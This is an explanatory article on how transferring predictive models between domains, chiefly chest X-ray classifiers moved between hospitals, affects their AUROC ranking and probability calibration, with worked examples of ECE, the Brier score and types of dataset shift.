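# How transfer learning changes the ranking quality and calibration of predictive models

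## Transfer learning, ranking and calibration

Transfer learning means taking a model trained on one task or population, the source domain, and adapting it to or using it on another, the target domain. Wu and He's (2024) survey, *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, defines it by the purpose that knowledge from the source should make predictions in the target better than training on the target's own data alone would.

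Models that predict probabilities can be judged on both ranking quality and calibration. A model has good ranking quality, also called discrimination, if it scores cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. It has good calibration if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases given 0.8 have the outcome. Transfer can damage one without damaging the other in hospital risk models, image classifiers and language models.

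A hospital may train a classifier to estimate from its chest X-rays whether a patient has a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Another hospital, with different scanners and patients, may then want to use it. Researchers often recreate this situation with public image collections. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on films from Stanford and Hanoi. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained theirs on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. Their training started from weights fitted to ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so CheXpert was the target of one transfer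 and the source of the next.

### From score to action

For each finding the network computes a raw number $z$, the logit, which can take any value. A fixed function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to 0.5 and a logit of 2 to about 0.88. When a model must choose among several mutually exclusive classes, the softmax function converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, but only a low calibration error justifies reading them as probabilities, a point that *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) makes about a classifier of starlight. It is safer to call the outputs scores until their calibration has been checked.

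Hospitals use such scores to sort cases, trigger an action, or state a risk. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that did all three. The software checked each chest film for ten findings, using thresholds the team had fixed in advance. It assigned each film one of four urgency levels based on the findings it flagged, and those levels set the order of the radiologists' reading list. When a radiologist opened a film, the screen showed a heat map and a probability beside each finding.

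Sorting is the least demanding use of a score, because only the order matters. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* describes a class of software that only sorts, moving urgent images up a specialist's queue and passing on no other information from them. A clinic can also convert scores to percentiles and fast-track as many patients as it has room for, as in the breast-screening programme described in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*. But percentiles depend on the population used to calculate them, so a cut-off that selects the top tenth of films at hospital A may select far more or far fewer than a tenth at hospital B.

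Acting on a model's scores requires an operating point, the score above which an action is taken. Developers commonly choose it on a validation split, labelled data that they don't use to fit the weights but do use for decisions such as when to stop training. Chapagai and colleagues tuned a threshold for each finding on NIH validation films and used the same thresholds for the other hospitals.

For medical decisions, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, want the threshold to come from the consequences of acting. Suppose that treating a sick patient brings benefit $b$ and treating a healthy one does harm $h$. Treatment pays on average when $pb > (1-p)h$, so the threshold $t$ satisfies

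$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{h}{b}.$$

Their example is a model for ovarian tumours with a recommended threshold of 10%. At that threshold a surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. This ratio holds only if the predicted probability $p$ matches the real probability. A prediction shown on a screen must also match it, because a doctor may weigh the number against other evidence or repeat it to the patient.

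### Four ways to reach the second hospital

Hospital B can run hospital A's model without changing its weights or threshold, supplying only its own films. This option takes the least effort, and both chest X-ray studies above examine it.

To see what the other routes change, it helps to split the network in two, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, do. A feature extractor $g_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ turns a film $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. A head $v$, here a single linear layer, combines these into a score:

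$$f(x) = v^\top g_\theta(x).$$

In a linear probe, hospital B freezes $\theta$ and fits only $v$, using films its own radiologists have labelled. Because the extractor stays fixed, the result depends heavily on the quality of its features. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used probes to compare eight foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and meant for adaptation to many tasks. One of them, CheXagent, has 316 million parameters and summarises a film in 1,024 features, so a probe for one finding has only about a thousand weights to fit.

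Full fine-tuning updates $\theta$ and $v$ together, starting from the pretrained values. This can adapt the features to the new task, but it can also destroy useful ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues guarded against this by using a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ for the extractor and $10^{-4}$ for the head, so that the extractor changed far more slowly. Whether hospital B uses a probe or full fine-tuning, it ends up with a different function from films to scores, so it has no reason to expect hospital A's threshold to mean the same thing.

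Hospital B may instead have thousands of films but nobody with time to label them. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on A's labelled films together with B's unlabelled ones. If A cannot share its films, source-free adaptation uses only the trained model and B's films. A common technique is to treat the model's own outputs on the new films as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, and train the model further on them. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes source-free methods, which work offline and pass over all the target films many times, from test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model while it is in use and handles each film once. None of these methods trains on diagnoses from hospital B, so nothing in the procedure directly ties the new scores to how often B's patients are ill.

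### Measuring ranking

Pick at random one film with a pneumothorax and one without, and call their scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that the model puts them in the right order, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-).$$

With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative films in a test set, the estimate is the same quantity over all the pairs:

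$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}} = \frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\left(\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ = s_j^-)\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model assigns scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two films with a pneumothorax, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three films without one. Pairing each film that shows a pneumothorax with each that doesn't gives six pairs. The model ranks five correctly but puts the 0.4 below the 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

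The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model flags, against the share of healthy patients that it flags by mistake. Medical researchers also call this area the c-statistic. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it doesn't show how well chosen the threshold in use is.

### Measuring calibration

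Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and let $S$ be the score. A model is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives out. The condition concerns everyone who shares a score, and the average can hide a good deal. If half the patients at 0.8 are women with a true risk of 0.7 and half are men with a true risk of 0.9, the equation holds and the number is wrong for all of them. Van Calster and colleagues call the equation moderate calibration. Strong calibration would require the right probability for every combination of the model's inputs, which they regard as unachievable in practice.

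A test set rarely has enough films at exactly 0.80 to check the equation directly, so analysts group neighbouring scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over $M$ bins, weighted by size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\right|.$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ films, $\bar{p}_m$ is their mean score, and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share that have the condition. For example, 100 films might fall into two bins. One bin holds 80 films with a mean score of 0.10, and four of them (5%) show a pneumothorax. The other holds 20 films with a mean score of 0.80, and 12 of them (60%) show one. The ECE is $0.8\times0.05 + 0.2\times0.20 = 0.08$.

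Expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. Medical statisticians therefore often add a fitted calibration intercept and slope. The intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, and the slope measures whether they are too extreme or too moderate.

Work on image classifiers and language models often uses a different quantity under the same name. This version compares the highest class probability, called the confidence, with how often the predicted class is correct. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from decision-tree models, points out that this ignores the other class probabilities, and adds a class-wise ECE that checks each class separately.

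The difference matters even with two classes. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to half its films, of which 20% are positive, and 0.9 to the other half, all of which are positive. It understates the risk by ten percentage points in both halves, and the formula above gives an ECE of 0.10. In the top-class version, every film has a confidence of 0.9. The predicted class is correct for 80% of the first half and 100% of the second, so average accuracy is also 0.9 and the ECE is zero. ECE values from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

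### Scores for both at once

Two further measures compare each probability with what happened to that patient, and they respond to discrimination and calibration together. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the usual objective in training classifiers:

$$\mathrm{LogLoss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Bigr).$$

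Some authors report the sum instead of the mean. For the five films in the AUROC example, the Brier score is 0.156 and the log loss, with natural logarithms, is 0.453. Lower values are better for both.

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives a probability of 0.01 to a film that shows a pneumothorax, that film adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log loss sum. At a probability of 0.001, the Brier penalty barely changes because it cannot exceed 1, while the log loss penalty rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit.

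Both measures are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Neither is easy to compare between hospitals. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the condition, a model that gives every patient the probability $\pi$ has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$. This score is 0.25 where half the patients are ill and about 0.01 where one in a hundred is, although the model does not separate ill patients from healthy ones at either hospital.

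### Testing at home and away

All these measures describe a model on a particular set of cases. In-distribution evaluation uses new cases from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution evaluation uses cases from another. Kumar and colleagues write the two as expected losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{id}}}\,\ell(f(x),y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{ood}}}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

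The loss $\ell$ can be the squared error or the log loss of a single case. Medical researchers distinguish internal validation from external validation, which uses patients from a different place, period or setting.

Whether data count as in-distribution depends on the model's history. Once hospital B has fine-tuned the classifier on its own films, B is in-distribution and A is not. The distinction is even less clear for foundation models, because their pretraining data may already contain the test collection. Li and colleagues note that CheXagent's pretraining data included the public films on which they tested pneumothorax detection.

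In-distribution results can also overstate a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues chose their best networks using a CheXpert validation split of 202 X-rays, then used the same X-rays as the in-distribution test. This tends to raise measured performance on the source data and so exaggerate any drop on the target data.

Hospital B starts with a classifier and a set of figures from hospital A. B's films may look different from A's, pneumothorax may be more or less common there, or the same shadow may imply a different risk. An average over all of B's patients could look fine even if the scores are misleading for elderly patients or those in intensive care. When the software goes live, B may have no confirmed diagnoses to compare with the scores. The open questions are whether ranking and calibration each survive the transfer, for which patients, and how B could tell.

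## Why good ranking does not guarantee usable probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order in which a model places cases. Hospital B can therefore measure the same AUROC that hospital A reported while every probability on its screens is wrong. A short proof shows why. Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function, so that $g(a) > g(b)$ whenever $a > b$, and apply it to every score:

$$\begin{aligned}
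\mathrm{AUROC}(g(S)) &= P\big(g(S^+) > g(S^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(g(S^+) = g(S^-)\big)\\
&= P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)\\
&= \mathrm{AUROC}(S).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because $g$ keeps every pair in its original order and creates no new ties. Afrin and Shihab (2026) call this property rank invariance in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit of language models that grade answers.

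Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two films that show a pneumothorax, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three films that don't. The positive film scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6. The mean score is 0.54, although only 40% of the films are positive. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 5/6 but lowers the mean to 0.27, which is below the true rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags both pneumothoraces and one other film using the original scores, but no films using the halved scores.

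Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example with ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model with a recommended threshold of 10%. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman's estimated risk could then exceed 1%, so every woman would fall below the threshold and be advised against extensive surgery.

The proof requires the same strictly increasing function for every case. If a function gives the scores 0.6 and 0.7 the same value, the misordered pair becomes a tie and the AUROC rises to 5.5/6. The order can also change if the function differs between films. For example, halving only the 0.9 puts that film below the one scored 0.7, and the AUROC drops to 4/6.

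### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

If 16% of hospital B's patients have a condition, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.16 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help decide whose film to read first. A model that gives 0.02 to every patient with the condition and 0.01 to everyone else has an AUROC of 1, but a doctor who took its probabilities literally would think that the patients with the condition almost certainly didn't have it.

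The calibration failure is easier to repair than the ranking failure. With some labelled cases, hospital B could learn to read 0.02 as "ill" and 0.01 as "healthy". But if a model gives every patient the same score, recalibrating that score cannot separate one patient from another, so the hospital would need a different model or more information about its patients.

Two networks that rank about equally well can differ greatly in calibration. Zhang and colleagues tested two standard image networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on the same 1,702 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The ResNet's AUROC was 0.855 and the DenseNet's was 0.853, but their expected calibration errors were 0.181 and 0.100, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A hospital comparing only AUROCs would have had no reason to prefer the better-calibrated DenseNet.

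Ranking also worsened in this transfer. Across the two networks and two findings, AUROC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, although the CheXpert figures come from only 202 films. Ranking stays the same if a transfer distorts the scores monotonically, but real transfers may also distort them in other ways.

### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition of the Brier score shows how much calibration and discrimination each contribute to it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) traces it to a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Group the cases so that everyone in group $k$ has the same prediction $p_k$. Let $w_k$ be the group's share of all cases, $\bar{y}_k$ the share of the group that has the outcome, and $\pi$ the share of all cases that has it. Then

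$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar{y}_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration term of the Brier score is the squared gap between predictions and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies spread around the overall rate, and a larger spread lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common the outcome is, so no model can change it.

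Suppose that in the ECE example of 100 films, all 80 films in the first bin score exactly 0.10 and all 20 in the second score exactly 0.80. Four films in the first bin and 12 in the second are positive. The table compares these scores with three alternatives for the same films.

| Scores for the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.80 (original) | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.83 |
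| 0.01 and 0.08 (divided by ten) | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 and 0.60 (observed rates) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.086 | 0.83 |
| 0.16 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.50 |

Dividing the scores by ten keeps the AUROC at 0.83 but makes the Brier score worse than that of a constant prediction. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* uses the comparison with a constant prediction as a minimum standard, so a useful forecast must have more resolution than calibration error.

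Resolution and AUROC are related but not interchangeable. If the model swapped its two scores, giving 0.80 to the healthier group, the AUROC would fall to 0.17. Resolution in Murphy's formula would stay at 0.048 because the groups' observed rates would still be 5% and 60%. The whole mistake would appear as calibration error. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that researchers agree on what the three terms should mean but still dispute their exact form. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) estimates the terms with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from scores to outcomes. With that method, the swapped scores would have zero discrimination.

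Resin used the decomposition to re-examine an experiment by Gupta and Ramdas on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Gupta and Ramdas had compared ways of correcting the probabilities of trained classifiers and judged the results by calibration error alone. Their best method was a form of histogram binning, which sorts a class's scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency of that class in the bin. All images in a bin then share one probability for that class, even if the network gave them different scores.

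Resin found that this method cut the calibration term from 0.039 to 0.003, averaged over seven networks and with all terms multiplied by 100. But discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128, the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and the share of images classified correctly dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. The experiment involved no change of domain, but a team correcting a transferred model could make the same mistake if it watched only the calibration error.

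### Why expected calibration error can mislead

Sampling noise also counts as miscalibration in the ECE. Suppose a bin holds ten films, all with a score of 0.5 and a true risk of 0.5. The model is exactly right, but the bin will often contain four or seven positives instead of five. The average absolute gap between the score and the observed rate of positives is 0.12, whereas with 1,000 films in the bin it would be about 0.013. Because the ECE uses absolute values, errors in different bins cannot cancel.

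In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating classifiers whose true calibration they knew. With 200 cases and the usual 15 bins of equal width, a perfectly calibrated classifier typically appeared to have a large error. Estimates can also be too low. Suppose half the films in a wider bin have a score of 0.42 and a true risk of 0.52, and the other half have a score of 0.58 and a true risk of 0.48. Each prediction is wrong by 0.10, but the errors cancel because the bin's mean score and expected frequency are both 0.50.

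Using more bins reduces the cancellation of overestimates and underestimates within each bin, but leaves fewer cases per bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The choice of bins can affect which correction method a team adopts. In their tests on ten image classifiers, selecting by standard ECE led to the same correction method as selecting by the researchers' best estimate of the true error in only three cases. With their own version of ECE, which sets the number of bins from the data, the selections matched in seven.

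Calibration error is also hard to measure for language models, because they tend to output confidence scores in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Most of its answers had a confidence such as 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the bins with a fitted classifier, partly because bins become impractical when there are many classes.

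The sample-size effect causes the most trouble for a transferred model, because hospital B will often have far fewer labelled films than hospital A. Its ECE would then tend to be higher even if the model were equally well calibrated at both. A fair comparison needs the same binning and similar sample sizes, or an estimator that corrects for the bias.

### Two networks from NIH at Stanford and Hanoi

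The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues shows how far ranking and thresholds can diverge on real films. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. They used 76,491 NIH films for training and another 13,795 for validation. They then tested both networks on 21,834 further NIH films, 720 films from Stanford's CheXpert collection, and the 3,000-film test set of VinDr-CXR, a collection from two Hanoi hospitals. They counted each pairing of a film with a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

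The Stanford labels covered eight of the findings, and ten had enough positive films in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recomputed the NIH average for each set of findings:

| Network | NIH, eight findings | Stanford | NIH, ten findings | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.857 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.844 | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.886 |

Average AUROC fell by three or four points at Stanford and rose by six or seven in Hanoi. The rise probably has more to do with the labels than with the networks. Five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas the NIH labels come from automated searches of written reports and contain many errors. A wrong label lowers a network's AUROC even when the network classifies the film correctly.

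The thresholds transferred much less well. Chapagai and colleagues had tuned them at NIH to maximize the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged films that have the finding). At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lung tissue, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it detected only one of the 121 films with edema. The vision transformer detected none. The DenseNet's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

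Yet the DenseNet still ranked Stanford's films for edema with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.91 at NIH. Rescaling the scores would not have changed the AUROC, so the move did more than rescale them. The network ranked the films well but caught only one edema case in 121, so its threshold was in the wrong place. A different frequency of edema cannot by itself explain the missed cases, because sensitivity is calculated only from films that show edema. The DenseNet must have given lower scores to Stanford's edema films than to those at NIH.

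Sensitivity rose for some findings, so not every threshold had become too strict. The vision transformer's sensitivity rose from 0.495 to 0.700 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) at Stanford, and from 0.202 to 0.447 for fibrosis (scarring) in Hanoi. Applying the same adjustment to every finding would therefore have made predictions for some of them worse.

The study reports neither ECE nor Brier scores, so it provides evidence about operating points and only indirect evidence about calibration. The model's scores were unlikely to be good probabilities even at NIH, because training gave each positive edema film eight times the weight of a negative one to compensate for rare findings. In theory, this multiplies the predicted odds by eight, so a film with a true risk of 2% should get a score of about 14%. Multiplying all the odds by eight keeps the films in the same order, so it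 doesn't change AUROC.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps, heat maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction, could help separate correct flags from false ones. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and combined this with the network's confidence. Confidence was based mainly on the distance of a score from its threshold. Adding the saliency measure never raised the AUROC for this task by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it lowered the DenseNet's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. Confidence alone was a modest but more dependable guide. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's Hanoi flags reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

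### Which uses need only ranking

If a hospital uses predictions only to sort films or select a fixed share of patients, any strictly increasing distortion of them is harmless because the order stays the same. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* examines a policy of this kind. The hospital offers extra help to the 5%, 10% or 20% of discharged patients with the highest predicted risk of returning, so halving every prediction would not change who is selected.

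When treatment depends on a fixed risk threshold, poor calibration can change how many people are treated, even if the model ranks them well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

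Miscalibrated probabilities can mislead people even when no decision threshold is involved. The same paper gives the example of a model that estimates a couple's chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. If the model overestimates the chance for every couple, it gives them false hope, however well it ranks them.

Decisions that weigh expected harms and benefits also need correct probabilities. If ADNEX reported half the real risk, a surgeon using its 10% threshold would operate only when the real risk reached 20%, and so would accept only four unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour, instead of nine.

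Hospital B can sometimes correct such a decision by moving the threshold. When Van Calster and colleagues validated ADNEX on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it had predicted. At the 10% threshold, it still identified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours. With the same relative weight given to missed cancers and false positives, the best threshold for these patients was 6%. Finding that threshold required confirmed diagnoses, and using it would not correct the predicted risk that a doctor gives a patient.

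A model's probabilities don't all have to be right for a threshold to work. A model can score poorly overall and still give good probabilities in the range where people make decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compared models for deciding who should take tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, where proposed thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted during training to perform well near 2%, had a worse Brier score than its competitors (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its average loss within the range of proposed thresholds was about 18% lower.

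It can be reasonable to judge some models by ranking alone. If an intensive care unit has ten free beds, staff must decide which ten patients need them most, and the exact risk of each may not matter. Flores and colleagues accept ranking measures when people compete for a fixed number of places and more would benefit than there are places. They object to these measures when each patient's treatment is a separate decision. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that fewer than 15% reported a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss.

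Sorting can depend on calibration when it combines several scores. For example, a radiology department may order one reading list by the most alarming finding on each film. If the scores for edema have fallen and those for atelectasis have risen, patients with edema will drop down the shared list, even though the ranking within each finding may be intact. The NIH thresholds failed in opposite directions for different findings, so a department that adopted those networks would have to check the combined order as well as the AUROC for each finding.

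## How differences between domains affect ranking and calibration

Hospital B's films can differ from hospital A's in several ways, and the kind of difference largely determines whether the ranking or the probabilities suffer. Let $X$ stand for a model's inputs, such as a film or a patient's age and blood results, and $Y$ for the outcome. A domain is a joint distribution of the two, which factors in two ways:

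$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

Calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome $Y$ given the inputs, whereas AUROC depends on the distribution of the inputs given the outcome, because it compares the scores of positive and negative cases. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, classify shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes and which stays the same. They also discuss changes in the definition of a disease, which fit neither factorisation because $Y$ becomes a different variable.

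| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Can rise or fall | Holds if the model is right for every input |
| Label | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | Stays the same | Every logit is off by the same amount |
| Conditional | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the pure case | Can rise or fall | Usually fails |
| Label definition | The meaning of $Y$ | The patients and their inputs | Can rise or fall | Usually fails |

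### When the outcome becomes rarer

Suppose that 20% of hospital A's patients have a condition but only 5% of hospital B's do, and that ill patients' X-rays look the same at one hospital as at the other, as do healthy patients' X-rays. Under this label shift, a model's scores for ill patients have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do its scores for healthy patients. AUROC therefore stays the same, as do sensitivity and the false-positive rate at any fixed threshold.

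The probabilities, however, become wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a patient is ill are the odds before anyone sees the film, multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how much more often such a film comes from an ill patient than from a healthy one. The likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, so only the prior odds differ. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the source and target prevalences and $p_s$ is a correct probability at the source, the correct target probability $p_t$ satisfies

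$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\times\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

The prior odds are 1/4 at hospital A and 1/19 at hospital B, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 4/19. A score of 0.5, which means odds of 1, should become 4/23, or 0.17. A score of 0.8 should become 16/35, or 0.46. The correction subtracts 1.56 from every logit, so the uncorrected scores have the wrong calibration intercept, but their slope is still 1. To act at a real risk of 50% using the uncorrected scores, hospital B would have to raise its threshold from 0.50 to 0.83.

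*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts enlarged coronary arteries in Kawasaki disease, an inflammatory illness of young children. The outcome occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. If label shift were the only difference between the cities, the odds for patients with the same inputs would be 4.4 times as high in Fuzhou as in Suzhou. The researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to the difference in outcome rates and updated only the model's intercept.

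To use the formula, hospital B needs its own prevalence, either measured from confirmed diagnoses or estimated from unlabelled films. The formula also assumes that only prevalence has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in image characteristics can affect the distribution of a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence does. Hospital B could see its scores fall, conclude that the disease is rarer there, and apply a prevalence correction when the actual cause is the scanner.

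### When the mix of patients changes

Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals, but the mix of inputs differs. Suppose a model gives every patient the correct risk. At hospital A, half the patients have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.9. The high-risk half includes 90% of the patients who have the outcome and 10% of those who don't. A random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and ties with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.81+0.09=0.90$. At hospital B, half the patients have a risk of 0.4 and half a risk of 0.6, and the same calculation gives an AUROC of $0.36+0.24=0.60$.

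The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and half the patients at each have the outcome. AUROC is lower at hospital B only because its patients' risks are closer together, and no other model using the same inputs could do better. A drop in AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become less valid. *Model-Based ROC Curve* makes this point about external validation, where differences in case mix (the kinds of patient in each sample) make AUROCs hard to compare.

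Calibration is guaranteed to survive covariate shift only if the model is right for every combination of inputs, not just on average among patients who share a score. The earlier score of 0.8, shared by women with a true risk of 0.7 and men with a true risk of 0.9, is calibrated only if the group has equal numbers of each. If three-quarters of the patients with that score at hospital B are men, 85% of the group will have the outcome. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of patient in the source data, so a model that is correct for adults may be wrong for children if the source had none.

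### When the same inputs imply a different risk

Conditional shift, which Butler and colleagues call concept shift, can arise when doctors change how they treat a disease. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.9, and a new treatment halves both risks to 0.05 and 0.45. The old model still ranks the patients correctly, but its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. Its AUROC also falls from 0.90 to 0.77, because fewer of the high-risk patients now have the outcome. If doctors instead treat only the high-risk half and reduce their risk to 0.05, the patients with higher scores now have the lower risk, and AUROC falls to 0.41.

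Researchers disagree about which kind of shift a change of scanner causes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists it as a cause of covariate shift, whereas Butler and colleagues use imaging equipment as an example of a change in $P(X\mid Y)$. The classification depends on how the new scanner changes the images. If a given pattern of pixels still implies the same risk, the shift is covariate. But if fluid in the lungs looks fainter on the new machine, a faint shadow there implies more disease than it did before, and neither ranking nor calibration is guaranteed to hold.

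The edema results from Stanford fit this problem. The DenseNet missed almost every case there, which label shift alone could not explain. Stanford's patients may have had milder edema, or the same edema may have looked different on its films. These two explanations call for different remedies, but the scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

Butler and colleagues illustrate the risk of choosing the wrong remedy with a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the training data to match, which helps little. The model fails because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should recalibrate the measurements instead.

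### When the label means something else

Doctors sometimes redefine the outcome itself. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose criteria changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction when Sepsis-3 replaced Sepsis-2. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

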